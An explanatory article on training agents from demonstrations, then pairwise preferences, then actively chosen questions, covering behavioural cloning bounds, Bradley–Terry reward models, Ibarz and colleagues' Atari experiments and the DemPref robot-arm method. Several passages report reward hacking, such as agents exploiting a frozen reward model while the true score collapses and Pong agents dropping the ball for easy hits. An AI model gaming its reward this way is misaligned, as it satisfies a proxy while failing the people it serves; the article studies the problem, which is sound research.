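# Training agents with demonstrations, then preferences, then chosen questions

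## Three kinds of human help and why they are put in sequence

Many artificial agents make decisions in sequence. A robot arm moves its joints many times a second, a game-playing program presses a button on every frame, and a language model writes a text one fragment at a time. The rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes is called its policy, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Engineers often train a policy by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things, collects a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it. This works well where somebody can write the reward down, as with the score of a game, but writing a reward for household tasks is much harder. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They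 point out that a simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that earns the reward but leaves the person dissatisfied, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

People can supply what the formula lacks by doing the task while the agent records it, by judging the agent's own attempts, and by answering questions that the learning program has selected. Staged training uses these kinds of help in that order.

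A robot arm can learn to set a full cup down on a table from three kinds of human help. A person first steers the arm through the motion, say twenty times, with a remote controller or by moving the arm directly. Each run records a list of states (camera images and joint positions) and the action the person took in each, and the learner fits a policy that reproduces those actions. Next, the arm makes its own attempts, and the person watches recordings of them two at a time and picks the better one. From these choices, the learner computes a scoring function and then a policy that scores well. Finally, the program estimates how much it would learn from each possible question and asks the person only the most useful ones, instead of showing whatever pair comes up. The person still chooses between two recordings, but should have to do so far fewer times.

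### Copying the expert

A recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a trajectory that a person produces by doing the task is a demonstration. Imitation learning means learning a policy from demonstrations without any reward signal. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded state as an exam question and the expert's action as the right answer. Given $n$ demonstrations of $T$ steps each, the learner picks the policy that makes the expert's actions most probable:

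$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$. If the expert lowered the cup in some state and the policy gives that move a probability of 0.5, the step contributes $\log 0.5 = -0.69$ to the sum. If the probability is 0.9, the step contributes $-0.11$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language models learn to predict text with the same objective.

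A major advantage of the method is that the robot does not have to move while it learns. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a quadrotor that learned to fly along a forest trail from images taken by cameras on a hiker. Each image was labelled with the direction the hiker walked.

The weakness of demonstrations is that they leave out some states the trained arm can reach. A competent person never lets the cup move towards the edge of the table, so no demonstration shows how to bring it back. If the arm drifts two centimetres that way, its next prediction is less reliable than the last, and the cup may drift further. This gap between the states in the demonstrations and the states the policy reaches by itself is called distribution shift.

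*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound on the damage. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it for any task in which each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability $e$ in the states that the expert visits, its total penalty over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $eT^2$. The $T$ is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can spoil every step after it.

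With $e = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, which is the most that any policy could lose in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing at a one per cent error rate. Actual losses can be smaller but still considerable. Ross and colleagues quote an exact formula for a sequence-prediction problem of Kääriäinen's, in which a wrong prediction can cause errors in later ones. With the same numbers, it gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if errors were independent.

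Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $ueT$ if the expert also supplies the right action in states that the policy reached on its own. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u = 1$, the total in the example is 1 instead of 100.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of correction. In the $eT^2$ bound, $e$ measures disagreement on the expert's states, but in the $ueT$ bound it measures disagreement on the policy's own states, which the expert has to work to reduce. More importantly, $u$ is small only where mistakes are recoverable. An expert can slide a cup back from the edge of a table, but if the cup falls and breaks, the loss continues to the end of the task, so $u$ approaches $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026) makes the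 same point with the example of a walk along a cliff: testing a policy on recorded expert states cannot show whether it recovers from its own mistakes, but practice doesn't help either when a mistake can't be undone.

Later theory has narrowed the gap. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that some policy in the learner's repertoire matches the expert exactly, and that the policy shares its parameters across time steps, as nearly all neural policies do. Behavioural cloning with the log-probability objective then falls short of the expert, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by no more than

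$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$ and not to its square. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no scheme of expert correction can improve on this dependence on $T$.

The argument counts whole trajectories. The expert and the policy pass through identical states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the expert's run or the policy's. A bound on that chance needs no extra factor of $T$. This does not contradict the older result, which gives the worst case for a fixed error per step. In experiments with a simulated walking body and the Atari game BeamRider, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall, scaled for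 the length of the task, did not increase as the task got longer.

This result may not carry over to the cup, because the experts in those two experiments were trained with reinforcement learning. A person sets a cup down a little differently each time. For experts who vary in this way, Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ in the worst case, and that correction does not remove the problem in general. They also accept that copying is unstable in practice and that interaction probably helps there, for reasons that the assumptions of current theory are too coarse to capture. So $eT^2$ is best read as a worst-case warning, and it is a poor forecast of what will happen in practice.

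### Judging two attempts

Preference-based learning starts from comparisons, which are human judgements of which of two behaviours is better. The behaviours are usually clips, or short pieces of trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds and let people prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. They discarded the pairs that people declined to compare. The learner uses the remaining answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores each step so that the clips' total scores predict people's judgements.

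The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score lets the scores take any value. For two clips with total scores $R_1$ and $R_2$,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

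Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to a clip in which the arm lowers the cup gently, and 1.0 to one in which the cup lands with a knock. The predicted probability that a person prefers the gentle clip is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, predicting the chance of a win from the gap in points.

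Training then minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and answers:

$$L = -\sum \left[\, y \log P(1 \succ 2) + (1-y) \log P(2 \succ 1) \,\right]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1, 0 if they chose clip 2, and one half if they called the clips equal. Choosing the gentle clip adds $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss, while choosing the clip with the knock adds 1.31, a larger penalty that pushes the two scores towards or past each other. The learner then runs reinforcement learning, treating the reward model's predicted scores as a real reward. The formula and loss have hardly changed in years; *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) sets up reward learning with the same two equations.

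Two assumptions in this model affect how it handles poor data. The first is that people make fewer mistakes as the difference between clips grows. But a tired rater can press the wrong key on even the easiest pair, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random. This lowers the prediction above only from 0.73 to 0.71, but it keeps the predicted probability of any answer from falling below 0.05, so a single mistake cannot produce an enormous loss.

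The other assumption, that one scale can order everything, may fail when several people give the answers. If some care most about speed, others about noise and others about where the cup ends up, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Swamy points out that no reward model can fit such data accurately, however many comparisons the raters supply.

### What an answer is worth, and what it costs

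A comparison has two possible answers, so it gives at most one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), a paper on a software library for this kind of learning, illustrates the limit with two recordings of a car at a junction, one speeding up and the other slowing down. A comparison often gives much less than one bit. If the learner can already predict the answer with probability 0.73, the answer gives at most 0.84 bits, and at 0.99 it gives at most 0.08. Adding a third option for "equal" raises the limit to about 1.6 bits, while careless answers reduce the information gained.

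*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) observes that every state in a demonstration comes with an action label. If a robot arm has eight possible moves at each of 100 steps, one demonstration could in principle provide up to 300 bits of information. The actual amount is far smaller, because consecutive moves resemble each other and many have no bearing on what the person cares about. Demonstrations also become repetitive. In simulations on small grids of coloured squares, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) found that demonstrations were very informative at first and then levelled off, while comparisons provided information more slowly but eventually provided more in total.

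Demonstrations take skill. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) notes that people find it difficult to guide a robot with many degrees of freedom (joints that can move independently), and suggests that choosing between finished trajectories is easier. Demonstrations can also require special equipment. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs*, a popular account by a co-author of the 2021 survey, contrasts virtual-reality rigs for remote control with the mouse and keyboard that people can use to give preferences from home. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a task description of one or two sentences, and the contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Preferences can also teach tasks that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated body with about an hour of feedback.

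### Choosing what to ask

If most answers teach the learner little, it helps to choose the questions. In active querying, the learner chooses what to ask the expert by estimating how useful the answer will be. One common estimate is information gain, the expected drop in the learner's uncertainty. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to active learning, where a program that chooses its own examples can reach higher accuracy with fewer of them.

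The learner may request a comparison. It searches for a pair of clips where it cannot predict which one the expert will prefer, then uses the answer to update the reward model. In the cup example, the pair might show a slow placement near the edge and a quick one in the middle. The expert only has to choose between the clips, and can do so the next morning.

The learner may instead ask for an action or a demonstration. It looks for a state in which it does not know what to do, such as a cup with its handle turned to the wall, and the answer becomes a new training example for the policy. The expert must be able to perform the task, and must be present if the robot is waiting with the cup in its gripper. Asking fewer questions of one kind therefore does not bring the same benefit as asking fewer of the other. Halving the number of comparisons may save an office worker ten minutes, while halving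 the requests for actions determines whether one operator can supervise two robots instead of one.

Judging attempts and choosing questions often happen at the same time. In Christiano and colleagues' system, three processes run at once. The policy acts and improves against the current reward model, the program picks pairs of clips from the newest trajectories for a person to compare, and the program refits the reward model to all the answers so far. These processes overlap because which pair is worth showing depends on what the reward model has already learned and on what the policy now does. Christiano and colleagues also found that fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting flaws in the reward model. A "stage" is therefore more a kind of help than a period of time, and many systems have two recognisable phases or leave out one kind of help.

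### The case for the order

Demonstrations come first because they give the learner a competent and reasonably safe start. An untrained arm would knock over many cups before it produced two clips worth comparing, and according to The Gradient's article, trial and error at the level of single movements suits simulated agents but not physical robots. The order also matters because a chosen question gets better the more the learner already knows, while a demonstration that the expert records without reference to the learner is the same whenever it arrives. Bıyık and colleagues build their library on this pattern, and cite a proof in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) that starting with demonstrations and then moving to chosen comparisons is optimal.

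But starting from demonstrations can also hold a learner back. Zhang and colleagues recall that a Go program that learned entirely from its own play outperformed an earlier one that had begun by imitating human experts. Go has an exact reward and allows unlimited practice. The cup task has neither, so the case does not refute the premise for robots, but it does show that the value of demonstrations depends on what else the learner can learn from.

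Comparisons come next because they can correct the copied behaviour and even improve it beyond the demonstrator's. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete but can still help the athlete improve. Swamy suggests that judging may be a simpler function than doing, and so take less data to learn. In his experiments on summarising texts, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning did better than fitting the policy directly to the same comparisons. When the summaries were only two words long, and writing one was hardly more complex than judging one, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. This is decent evidence that judging is easier to learn, but not that human judgement reliably improves a policy beyond human performance. As a policy moves away from the demonstrations, it also produces behaviour that the reward model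 has seen in few clips, which makes reward hacking likely.

Whether chosen questions save the expert time depends on how well the learner estimates its own uncertainty, although this premise looks the safest because it seems to follow from counting the bits of information in each answer. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and reported that in some tasks this led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random. Choosing the pair whose verdict is hardest to predict can also select two nearly identical clips, which teach the learner little and irritate the person.

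Human time is a better measure than the number of labels for testing these premises, because a label can mean anything from a key press to a full run with a remote controller. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take between 35 and 58 minutes. Twenty demonstrations might take as long or longer, including failed attempts and time spent resetting the table, which published totals do not always count.

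Another measure is final performance, and the choice of baseline matters because a policy may beat its demonstrator and still do much worse than one trained on the true reward. Theoretical work usually measures regret, which is the total value lost over all rounds of learning compared with the best policy.

Behaviour under bad data is harder to establish. Celemin and colleagues note that human teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes, and have to adapt to a learner that keeps changing. Many experiments avoid these problems by replacing the person with a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. Such a program is useful for measuring how many questions a method needs, and Christiano and colleagues ran one alongside their human raters for comparison. But its answers are always consistent and correct, so a method that has learned only from such a program has not been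 tested for robustness to bad data.

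## Atari games: demonstrations first, then thousands of comparisons

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran an early full-scale test of demonstrations followed by comparisons, using deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. They trained agents on nine Atari games without letting them see the score. The agents learned first from recordings of an expert player and then from comparisons of short clips. The researchers could afterwards use the game scores to check how well each agent had learned to play.

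Ibarz and colleagues started from the system of Christiano and colleagues, which used no demonstrations. Its policy began with random weights, so the first 500 comparisons in each game were between clips of an agent pressing buttons at random. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, it made substantial progress on most of seven Atari games, but in Q*bert it never got past the first level. Ibarz and colleagues expected demonstrations to help with two weaknesses of this system. An agent that explores at random sees little of the game, so its clips give people little to judge, and comparisons yield only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

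### The training protocol

The policy here is a network that estimates the value of each possible action, meaning the total future reward that the agent can expect after taking it. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had worked out how to teach such a network from recordings, and Ibarz and colleagues reused both their method and their recordings. The imitation part is a penalty that pushes the expert's action above all the others:

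$$J_E = \max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) \,\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_E$ is the action the expert took. The margin $l$ is 0 for the expert's action, and the 2018 experiments set it to 1 for every other action. If the network's estimate is 2.0 for the expert's action and 1.5 for the best alternative, the penalty is $1.5 + 1 - 2.0 = 0.5$. If the expert's value stays at 2.0, the penalty disappears only when the best alternative falls to 1.0 or lower.

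Training goes through these steps:

1. The policy trains on the expert's recordings alone, for 20,000 small batches of data.
2. The cloned policy plays the game, and the program cuts 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. An annotator compares the clips in each pair.
4. The reward model trains on these first labels.
5. The policy trains on the recordings again, this time for 60,000 batches.
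6. The agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the reward model's scores. The annotator then labels new pairs from that play, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This cycle repeats 500 times, which makes 50 million steps.

The second round of training on the recordings lets the policy start to learn how valuable the expert's moves were, in addition to which moves the expert made. To estimate the value of an action, the network needs a reward at every timestep. The recordings don't include rewards, so the reward model has to supply them. In step 1 the reward model is still untrained and returns small random numbers, but by step 5 it has learned something from the first labels.

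Two further details affect the results. When the agent's memory is full, it drops the agent's oldest experience but permanently keeps the expert's recordings, and the imitation penalty applies to those recordings until the end of training. Labelling also slows down, from roughly 50 pairs per cycle at the start of training to about 5 at the end on the published schedule.

### Nine games and four set-ups

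Six of the nine games had appeared in the 2017 experiments. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because scoring points in them is very hard for an agent without demonstrations. They blacked out the score on the screen and withheld any signal that the agent had lost a life or finished a game, since either could reveal the reward.

They compared four set-ups: imitation of the recordings alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels. To make the automatic labels, the program pairs each clip from the first batch of comparisons with a random clip from the recordings and marks the expert's clip as better. The first batch has 500 pairs, or 1,000 clips, so this adds 1,000 labels without asking anyone. As Zhang and colleagues write in their survey, the method assumes that human trajectories are always preferable to the agent's.

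Each set-up with comparisons ran with 6,800 labels and with a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. The full 6,800 pairs show at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. In most runs, a program with access to the true score supplied the labels. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning labelled clips only for the set-up that combined demonstrations and comparisons without automatic labels, and only in the runs with 6,800 and 3,400 labels.

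The table shows average scores. The columns for the expert, comparisons alone and the full combination come from Ibarz and colleagues, and use all 6,800 synthetic labels. The columns for imitation and for demonstrations with the true score come from Hester and colleagues, who reported the best stretch of three million steps in each run, so scores can be compared only roughly across columns.

| Game | Expert | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
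|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,173 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 308 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | not listed | 35,000 | 105,929 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,638 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,457 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,793 |
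| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,362 |

### What each kind of help added

Adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in most games, but Ibarz and colleagues report different counts. They give seven of nine in their summary and again for runs with about 1,000 comparisons. Elsewhere they name Private Eye as the only exception, which makes eight, and say the advantage held in every condition in six games. These statements can all be true if they refer to different amounts of feedback. With all 6,800 labels and the automatic ones, the scores in the table exceed Hester and colleagues' imitation scores in all nine games, so seven of nine is best read as the result for a small number of comparisons.

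Imitation was easy to beat because it worked badly in almost every game. In Q*bert the cloned policy scored about 5,000, while the expert it copied averaged 89,000. The combined method closed only a small part of that gap. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in only two games, Pong and Enduro, and in Pong the expert had lost on average. The Breakout average of 85 also exceeds the expert's best score of 79, but the runs varied a great deal.

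Demonstrations helped most in games where points are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from comparisons alone made no progress. If an agent never reaches anything that scores, nearly every pair of clips is a tie, and the reward model has nothing to learn from. The main problem was exploration, more than the use of comparisons. Hester and colleagues trained a similar agent on the true score without demonstrations, and it averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye. Even a perfect reward was of little use to an agent that almost never received it, and demonstrations helped by showing the agent where to find points.

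A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically a single game played through, already improved performance significantly, and half of them gave about the same scores as the full set. In comments published with *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (NIPS 2018), a reviewer asked whether people's time would be better spent on more demonstrations than on comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues did not test this directly, but scores levelled off early, which suggests that more recordings from the same player would have added little.

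Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. At their rate of 750 labels an hour, the full budget of 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours. They counted the demonstrations at playing speed, from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 for Q*bert. In Q*bert, demonstrations plus 1,133 comparisons (about 2.9 hours of human time) produced better play than 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations (about 9.1 hours).

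Most of the hours used to calculate these savings are hypothetical, because a program supplied the labels instantly. The count also treats an hour from an expert game tester as equal to an hour from a contractor, and leaves out the time the tester had spent getting good at the game.

The size of the gain also depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used a different one. With 5,500 labels and no demonstrations, it scored about 13,000 in Q*bert, close to the 14,000 in the table, and 10,000 in Beamrider, more than twice the combined method's score. But it scored nothing in Enduro, where the 2018 agent reached 1,600 from comparisons alone. Changing the algorithm could thus matter as much as adding demonstrations, at least outside the games where points are hardest to find. So the result for those games is more convincing than the general claim that demonstrations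 halve the work.

### When demonstrations did harm

Enduro is a racing game in which the player tries to overtake other cars. The expert averaged 641 points, and the trained agents easily beat that in every condition, but agents trained with demonstrations scored lower than those trained without them. More comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations. A good explanation is that the demonstrations are kept permanently, so the imitation penalty keeps pushing the policy back towards the moves of a mediocre driver while the comparisons reward faster driving.

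Two of the three NIPS reviewers asked about this design, since an expert's play can be poor and the system never discards it. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation penalty during training. This improved scores in Enduro, as they had hoped, but reduced them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depends on the recordings, so no single setting suited both kinds of game.

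Rohin Shah drew a similar lesson in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In his reading, the method lets demonstrations override comparisons whenever the two conflict, which is good only if the demonstrations are good. He suggested that a system could detect these conflicts and follow the comparisons instead, and guessed that this would work across most Atari games. His suggestion assumes that the comparisons are more reliable than the demonstrations, but the human labels in this experiment were not always reliable.

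Automatic labels sometimes fail for much the same reason. They helped in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, probably because most ordinary pairs in such games are ties, while a label that favours the expert at least indicates a preference. In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged the cloned policy without these labels but improved on it with them. In Breakout, however, the labels lowered the score. A strong Breakout player opens a tunnel through the wall of bricks, so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks at once. The expert in the recordings never did this, so labels that prefer the expert's clips reward a style of play that misses the best strategy.

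A later approach does not assume that the expert is always right. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations (2019)* describes a method that learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worse to better, then looks for behaviour better than any of them. On Atari games, the method outperformed the demonstrator and tolerated modest errors in the ranking. It could also rank attempts automatically by watching a learner gradually improve and treating its later attempts as better.

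Learning from demonstrations was also sensitive to small visual differences. Ibarz and colleagues noticed by accident that a slight misalignment between the blacked-out score area in the recordings and the one in the agent's own view cut scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. A person would hardly notice the difference, but the policy treated the recorded states and its own as different situations, an extreme case of distribution shift. Adding noise to make the agent more tolerant hurt its performance.

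### Human labels and synthetic labels

In most games, contractors' labels worked about as well as the program's. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Part of the problem was ordinary mistakes by contractors, who gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 per cent of comparisons. To see how much this mattered, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on synthetic labels with different rates of deliberate error. At the contractors' error rate, the effect was minor in most games but considerable in Montezuma's Revenge. This makes sense if few pairs in that game contain any points, because each wrong label then cancels a larger share of what the reward model can learn.

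The rest came from what the contractors were trying to teach. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, and the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. The short clips may have contributed, since 1.7 seconds is often long enough to show a hit but not its result.

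Contractors also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the agent collects predicted reward by repeating something useless, although favouring exploration might have been expected to help in games where points are rare.

This kind of encouragement sometimes helps. In the 2017 experiments, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking in Enduro, and the agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the true score. This may be because each small step forward in Enduro leads to points, while in Montezuma's Revenge walking towards a door earns nothing unless the agent gets through it. If so, human judgement of short clips works best on tasks where people can recognise good play from moment to moment.

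Even error-free labels are limited, because a comparison does not record how much better one clip is. Compared with a clip worth 10 points, a clip worth 11 gets the same label as a clip worth 100. In Seaquest, where the player's submarine must collect divers and come up for air, the agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons not showing how much more the divers were worth than shooting enemies, and partly to having removed the end-of-game signal. They replaced that signal with a small penalty, which was less than the reward the agent gained from the extra shooting time.

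### What happened when the questions stopped

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the normal way, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The reward model's scores rose steadily during training while the true score collapsed, which is a clear case of reward hacking.

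The frozen model had learned from a full set of labels, and an agent had already used it successfully while the model was still developing. But those labels covered only the earlier agent's behaviour. A new agent plays differently and reaches situations that nobody has judged. The model gives some of these situations high scores by accident, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding them. The model was also only roughly accurate over short stretches of play, and an agent can exploit this by timing its actions well.

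Continued labelling breaks this process, because the more an agent relies on an exploit, the more likely an annotator is to see it. Suppose the agent discovers a useless trick that the reward model overrates, and repeats it until it takes up a tenth of the recent play from which the program draws clips. About one random pair of clips in five then contains the trick. The annotator sees a clip where nothing good happens and prefers the other one. Training on that answer lowers the reward model's score for the trick, and the agent moves on to something else.

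When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up endless rallies.

The remedy has limits. An exploit must become common before random clips reveal it, and late in training the annotator sees only about five pairs per cycle. Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen. The annotator must also recognise the exploit in a clip of under two seconds. The agent that dropped the ball for an easy hit was trained with continuous human labelling, and it did this because the behaviour matched what the contractors had been rewarding. Continued questions can bring the reward model closer to the annotators' judgements, but they can't correct the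 judgements themselves. Researchers later measured the same kind of over-optimisation in language models.

### Why the program chose clips at random

The 2018 system has no working third stage. The program asks questions throughout training, but it picks the clips at random.

Christiano and colleagues had selected pairs of clips by the disagreement within an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the labels. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. If the three models give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning, the variance is about 0.11, and a person's answer will show which model is closest. If all three predict a toss-up, at 50 per cent, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair.

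Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than random selection and slowed down the updates of the reward model, so they dropped the ensemble and used a single reward model for their experiments. The idea is sensible, since it separates pairs the model knows too little about from pairs that are close in quality. But this result, together with the tasks in which the 2017 selection rule had made things worse, is evidence against it.

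However, this result applies only to choosing questions by the variance of the networks' predictions. Christiano and colleagues themselves called the variance a crude approximation, and said that a program should ideally choose questions by the expected value of the answer. Three networks with the same design, trained on overlapping data, may well make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Ibarz and colleagues also mention the result only in passing and publish no scores for it, so readers cannot tell whether selection failed in every game or helped in some and hurt in others.

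The set-up also meant that better clip selection could help only a little. The program could choose only among clips that the agent had just produced, and in Montezuma's Revenge no choice among clips without points would have revealed where the points were. Random selection also has the advantage of showing the annotator each behaviour in proportion to how often the agent does it, which is how exploits were found. Selection based on disagreement within an ensemble might never show the annotator a trick that every member overrates.

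Labels also took little effort to obtain in these experiments because most came from a program. Using an ensemble added noticeable computing time, while saving a few hundred labels brought little benefit. The balance could be different where each answer takes up an expert's time. Later experiments with simulated bodies tested selection by uncertainty again, and the results varied by method.

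## A robot arm: one demonstration, then questions chosen for their information

A physical robot arm produces clips much more slowly than an Atari agent, which can make them as fast as a computer runs the game, and an ordinary user will not spend nine hours comparing the arm's movements. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues designed DemPref for this situation in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). In their study, people trained an arm in about 30 minutes, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by the program. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* later added a better way of choosing the questions, a rule for when to stop asking, and a proof that demonstrations should come first.

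DemPref needs so little data because its reward has only three or four unknown numbers in most of its tasks. The Atari reward model, by comparison, was a neural network that took screen images as input.

### A reward with three unknown weights

The main task used a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm on a mobile base. The arm had to reach a goal while staying low over the table and away from a box. The designers described every trajectory by three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table, and its average distance from the box. The reward is a weighted sum of these features:

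$$R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a trajectory, $\Phi(\xi)$ is its list of feature values, and $\omega$ is the list of weights the robot has to learn. Someone who worries about collisions puts a large weight on distance from the box. Only the proportions between the weights affect which trajectory is best, so DemPref limits the norm of $\omega$ to 1.

The robot keeps a belief $b(\omega)$, which is a probability distribution over the weights the person might have. At the start, all weights are equally likely. DemPref then assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate a trajectory the higher its reward, with a probability that grows exponentially. After the demonstrations $\xi^D$, the belief becomes

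$$b^0(\omega) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{\xi^D} \Phi(\xi^D)\Big)\, P(\omega)$$

where $P(\omega)$ is the starting belief and $\beta^D$ sets how far the robot trusts demonstrations. Suppose a demonstration scores 10 points higher under one set of weights than under another. With $\beta^D = 0.02$, the value in most of the experiments, the first set becomes 1.2 times as likely as the second. With $\beta^D = 0.2$, it becomes 7.4 times as likely. A low value suits people who struggle with the controls, since each demonstration then shifts the belief only slightly.

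This formula, as printed in both papers, omits a division by a sum over the trajectories the person could have chosen. The exact probability of a demonstration includes that sum, which changes with the weights. Without it, the formula accounts for how much reward a set of weights gives to the demonstration, but not for how much the same weights give to the alternatives. The belief is then highest for the weights that point in the same direction as the demonstrated features, even if a different trajectory would be best under those weights.

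Comparisons then refine the belief. After the person gives answer $q_i$ to question $Q_i$, the program multiplies the old belief by the probability of that answer:

$$b^{i+1}(\omega) \propto P(q_i \mid Q_i, \omega)\; b^i(\omega)$$

For two trajectories, $P(q_i \mid Q_i, \omega)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability, with rewards calculated from $\omega$. If two sets of weights start out equally likely, and the answer has a 95 per cent chance under one and 5 per cent under the other, their probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05. The program can't store a probability for every possible $\omega$, so it works with a random sample of weights drawn from the belief.

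### Two ways to choose a question

Palan and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, a leading method at the time. Each answer reduces the belief in weights that predicted a different answer, and the program looks for the question that should remove the most belief in total. With $M$ sampled sets of weights, the score of a question is

$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_{q \in Q} \Big( \frac{1}{M} \sum_{\omega} P(q \mid Q, \omega) \Big)^2$$

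The expression inside the large brackets is the robot's prediction for answer $q$, averaged over everything it considers possible. The score is therefore highest when the robot predicts that all answers are equally likely.

*Asking Easy Questions* proposed replacing this score with information gain:

$$I(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\, H(q \mid Q, \omega)$$

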